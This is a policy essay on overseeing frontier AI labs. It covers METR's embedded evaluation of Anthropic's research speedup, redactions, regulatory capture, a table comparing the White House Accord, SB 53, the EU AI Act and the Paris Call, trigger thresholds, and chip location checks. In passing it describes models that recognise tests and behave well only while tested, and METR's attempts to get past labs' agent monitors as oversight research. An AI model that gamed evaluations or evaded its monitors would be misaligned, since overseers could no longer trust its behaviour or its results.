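Evaluators who work inside a company can see what happens before release. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it was giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR has six evaluators there and that the company can't veto their findings.

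METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating was an early test of such access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

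In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, which METR had access to, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

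METR could publish that disagreement, but not most of its best evidence about the acceleration. The terms let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

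Redaction mattered much less in an earlier pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that, apart from a few exceptions it identified, those companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot examined whether AI agents inside the companies might go rogue, whereas the later assessment examined how the company speeds up its research. Competitors want that information, and a regulator would need it to control the pace. A legislature could avoid publishing this information by reading the evidence in private. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

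| Arrangement | Binding? | Who checks | If a company breaks it | Effect on the pace of capability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | No penalty | None required |
| SB 53 | Yes | California's emergency office receives reports and its attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation | None, though large developers must report on risks from internal use |
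| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the EU market | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines up to 3% of turnover, or withdrawal of the model | Indirect, through the threat of losing European customers |
| Paris Call | No | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | No penalty | None required |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Only by Anthropic's own commitment | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Evaluators can publish their conclusions | They can measure the pace but not limit it |

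### What Amodei's legislation would add

Amodei's proposed federal law, which is still only an outline, would make some of these voluntary arrangements mandatory. Its speed limit on recursive self-improvement and its rules on pacing would also restrict capability research directly, which nothing in the table does.

Congress could also pass a federal law that weakens existing state laws. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every safety rule. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. He would let federal law override state law on more ordinary matters, such as content labelling, but not on frontier safety.

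The outline does less to address other countries. In September Amodei called for coordination with China on safety while the US kept its export controls on chips. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Either government could use a hotline to warn the other about an escaped model, but preventing the other from building such a model would take a treaty along the lines of Plan A or Plan S.

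### Capture by the companies

Regulatory capture happens when an overseer starts to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, expects this to happen to embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors to be there and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fifth of that while working alongside its staff will eventually apply for those jobs, but they are hardly independent if Anthropic's backers pay them the full amount. Karpf thinks the likelier parallel is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

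Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants.

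METR's record is better than this suggests. A review it published in May (METR, 2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. By the autumn METR was estimating a speedup of that kind. METR also takes no payment from Anthropic, though it gets free use of the company's models. But a critical review causes Anthropic some embarrassment, and no evaluator has yet had to hold back a model worth billions.

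Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture's size is weak protection, even though it means the firm hardly depends on any one client. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, less than 1 percent of its worldwide revenue, but the accountants who worked on Enron's books had much more to lose than the firm did.

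The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 in response to Enron, is a partial answer to Karpf. It banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and made the lead partner on each audit rotate off after five years. It also made auditors wait a year before taking a top finance job at a client. It created a board to inspect auditors, funded mostly by a levy on public companies. A similar levy on AI developers could pay evaluators competitive salaries without letting any developer choose who gets the money. Karpf might well accept this, because he objects to oversight without a government behind it.

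### Restraint that suits the leaders

Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, believes Amodei's concern about safety is sincere, but argues that slowing down would also help the leading labs with several business problems. He calls these problems overhangs because they built up as models improved rapidly. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. Karpf adds that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and expects him to revise them if they hinder the company.

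A company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer. Suppose a leading lab earns $10 billion a quarter from its current model and must spend $5 billion to train the next one. A three-month delay for all labs would postpone that expense and keep the current model at the top of the market for longer. The lab would have good reason to support the delay even if AI posed no danger, so its support is weak evidence that the delay is wise. Its support may also end when a rival overtakes it, which makes a voluntary slowdown less reliable than a legal one.

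Fixed costs can favour large companies as well. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. California partly avoids this by imposing its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Governments can also set the length and terms of a slowdown. A private agreement among rivals to delay their products would look a lot like a cartel.

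### Rules that come before the measurements

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries that governments will lock in rules before anyone knows what to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees the same problem for evaluators. Cotra supports outside evaluation but thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature given the state of the science. An accountant can check a company's figures against agreed standards, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to take control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether its training just taught it to pass.

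METR's work at Anthropic shows how much estimates of AI progress can depend on method. Its main analysis of benchmark scores found that capability was rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If a law restricted any company whose rate of progress had doubled, lawyers could argue for years about whether Anthropic had reached the limit.

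A regulator can allow for such uncertainty by acting on a lower estimate. Suppose it wants to catch companies whose research has sped up 2.2 times, and its estimates have a standard error of 0.4. It would miss such a company 31 percent of the time with a trigger at 2.0, but only 7 percent of the time with a trigger at 1.6. The lower trigger would also catch more harmless companies. A company whose research had sped up only 1.4 times would set it off 31 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the trigger at 2.0. These false alarms are acceptable if the trigger only leads to an inspection, but much less so if it shuts down a company's research.

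Legislators can also start with the parts of a law that will last, such as access for evaluators, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents. These don't depend on knowing which benchmark will matter in 2028. An agency could set numerical thresholds later and revise them. Cotra proposes that companies publish more of the evidence about risk, so that researchers can work out what the standards should be. Waiting for settled science before passing any law would be a mistake, because much of the evidence that could settle it is inside the companies.

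### Too much power for the state

An agency that can stop dangerous models could also use that power to punish a developer the president dislikes. It could approve a political ally's weak safety case, or let the army use a model that nobody else may have. These risks are small under the accord because the companies police themselves, but each power that would make oversight effective would also increase them. Another concern is that an intelligence chief leads the American task force, since spy agencies have their own uses for powerful AI.

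Legislators can limit this danger by dividing the power. For example, a law could let an agency halt a training run for 30 days on its own authority but require a court's approval for anything longer. Evaluators could report to the legislature as well as to the agency, and publish at least their conclusions. Under Amodei's federal floor, state attorneys general and injured citizens could still sue a company that the president was protecting. Simple rules such as compute caps also help, because they leave officials less room for favouritism.

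None of this would restrain a government that ignores its courts. The EU AI Act also exempts national security, which covers the uses that would matter most in a coup. But a government could buy or seize powerful AI even without regulation, so the stronger reply to this objection is that the rules should also bind the government's own models, which neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act does.

### What regulators need from engineers

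Many of these powers are useless without technical work. The AI Office can order an evaluation, but someone has to design one that a model can't recognise and pass by behaving well only during the test. METR, which also gives the office technical help, has tried to get past the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents. An inspector learns much more from a test like this than from reading a company's description of its monitor. METR also warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve, so regulators may become unable to enforce a rule that works today.

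Export controls depend on engineering in the same way. Amodei supports a Chip Security bill. The version introduced in 2025 would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a trusted server in Virginia sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer, and the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in China. This method works only if the secret key that identifies the chip is very hard to copy. International limits on compute would need similar tools, along with the audited records of chip use that Dean and Larsen propose.

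Technical work could also reduce the damage from redaction. Before removing evidence from a report, a company could run the evidence through a hash function, which turns a file into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The company would then publish the code and keep the file. If Congress or a court obtained the file years later, it could use the code to confirm that nobody had edited the file since. The code would not show that the company had recorded the figures honestly, so someone independent would still have to be present when the company produced them.
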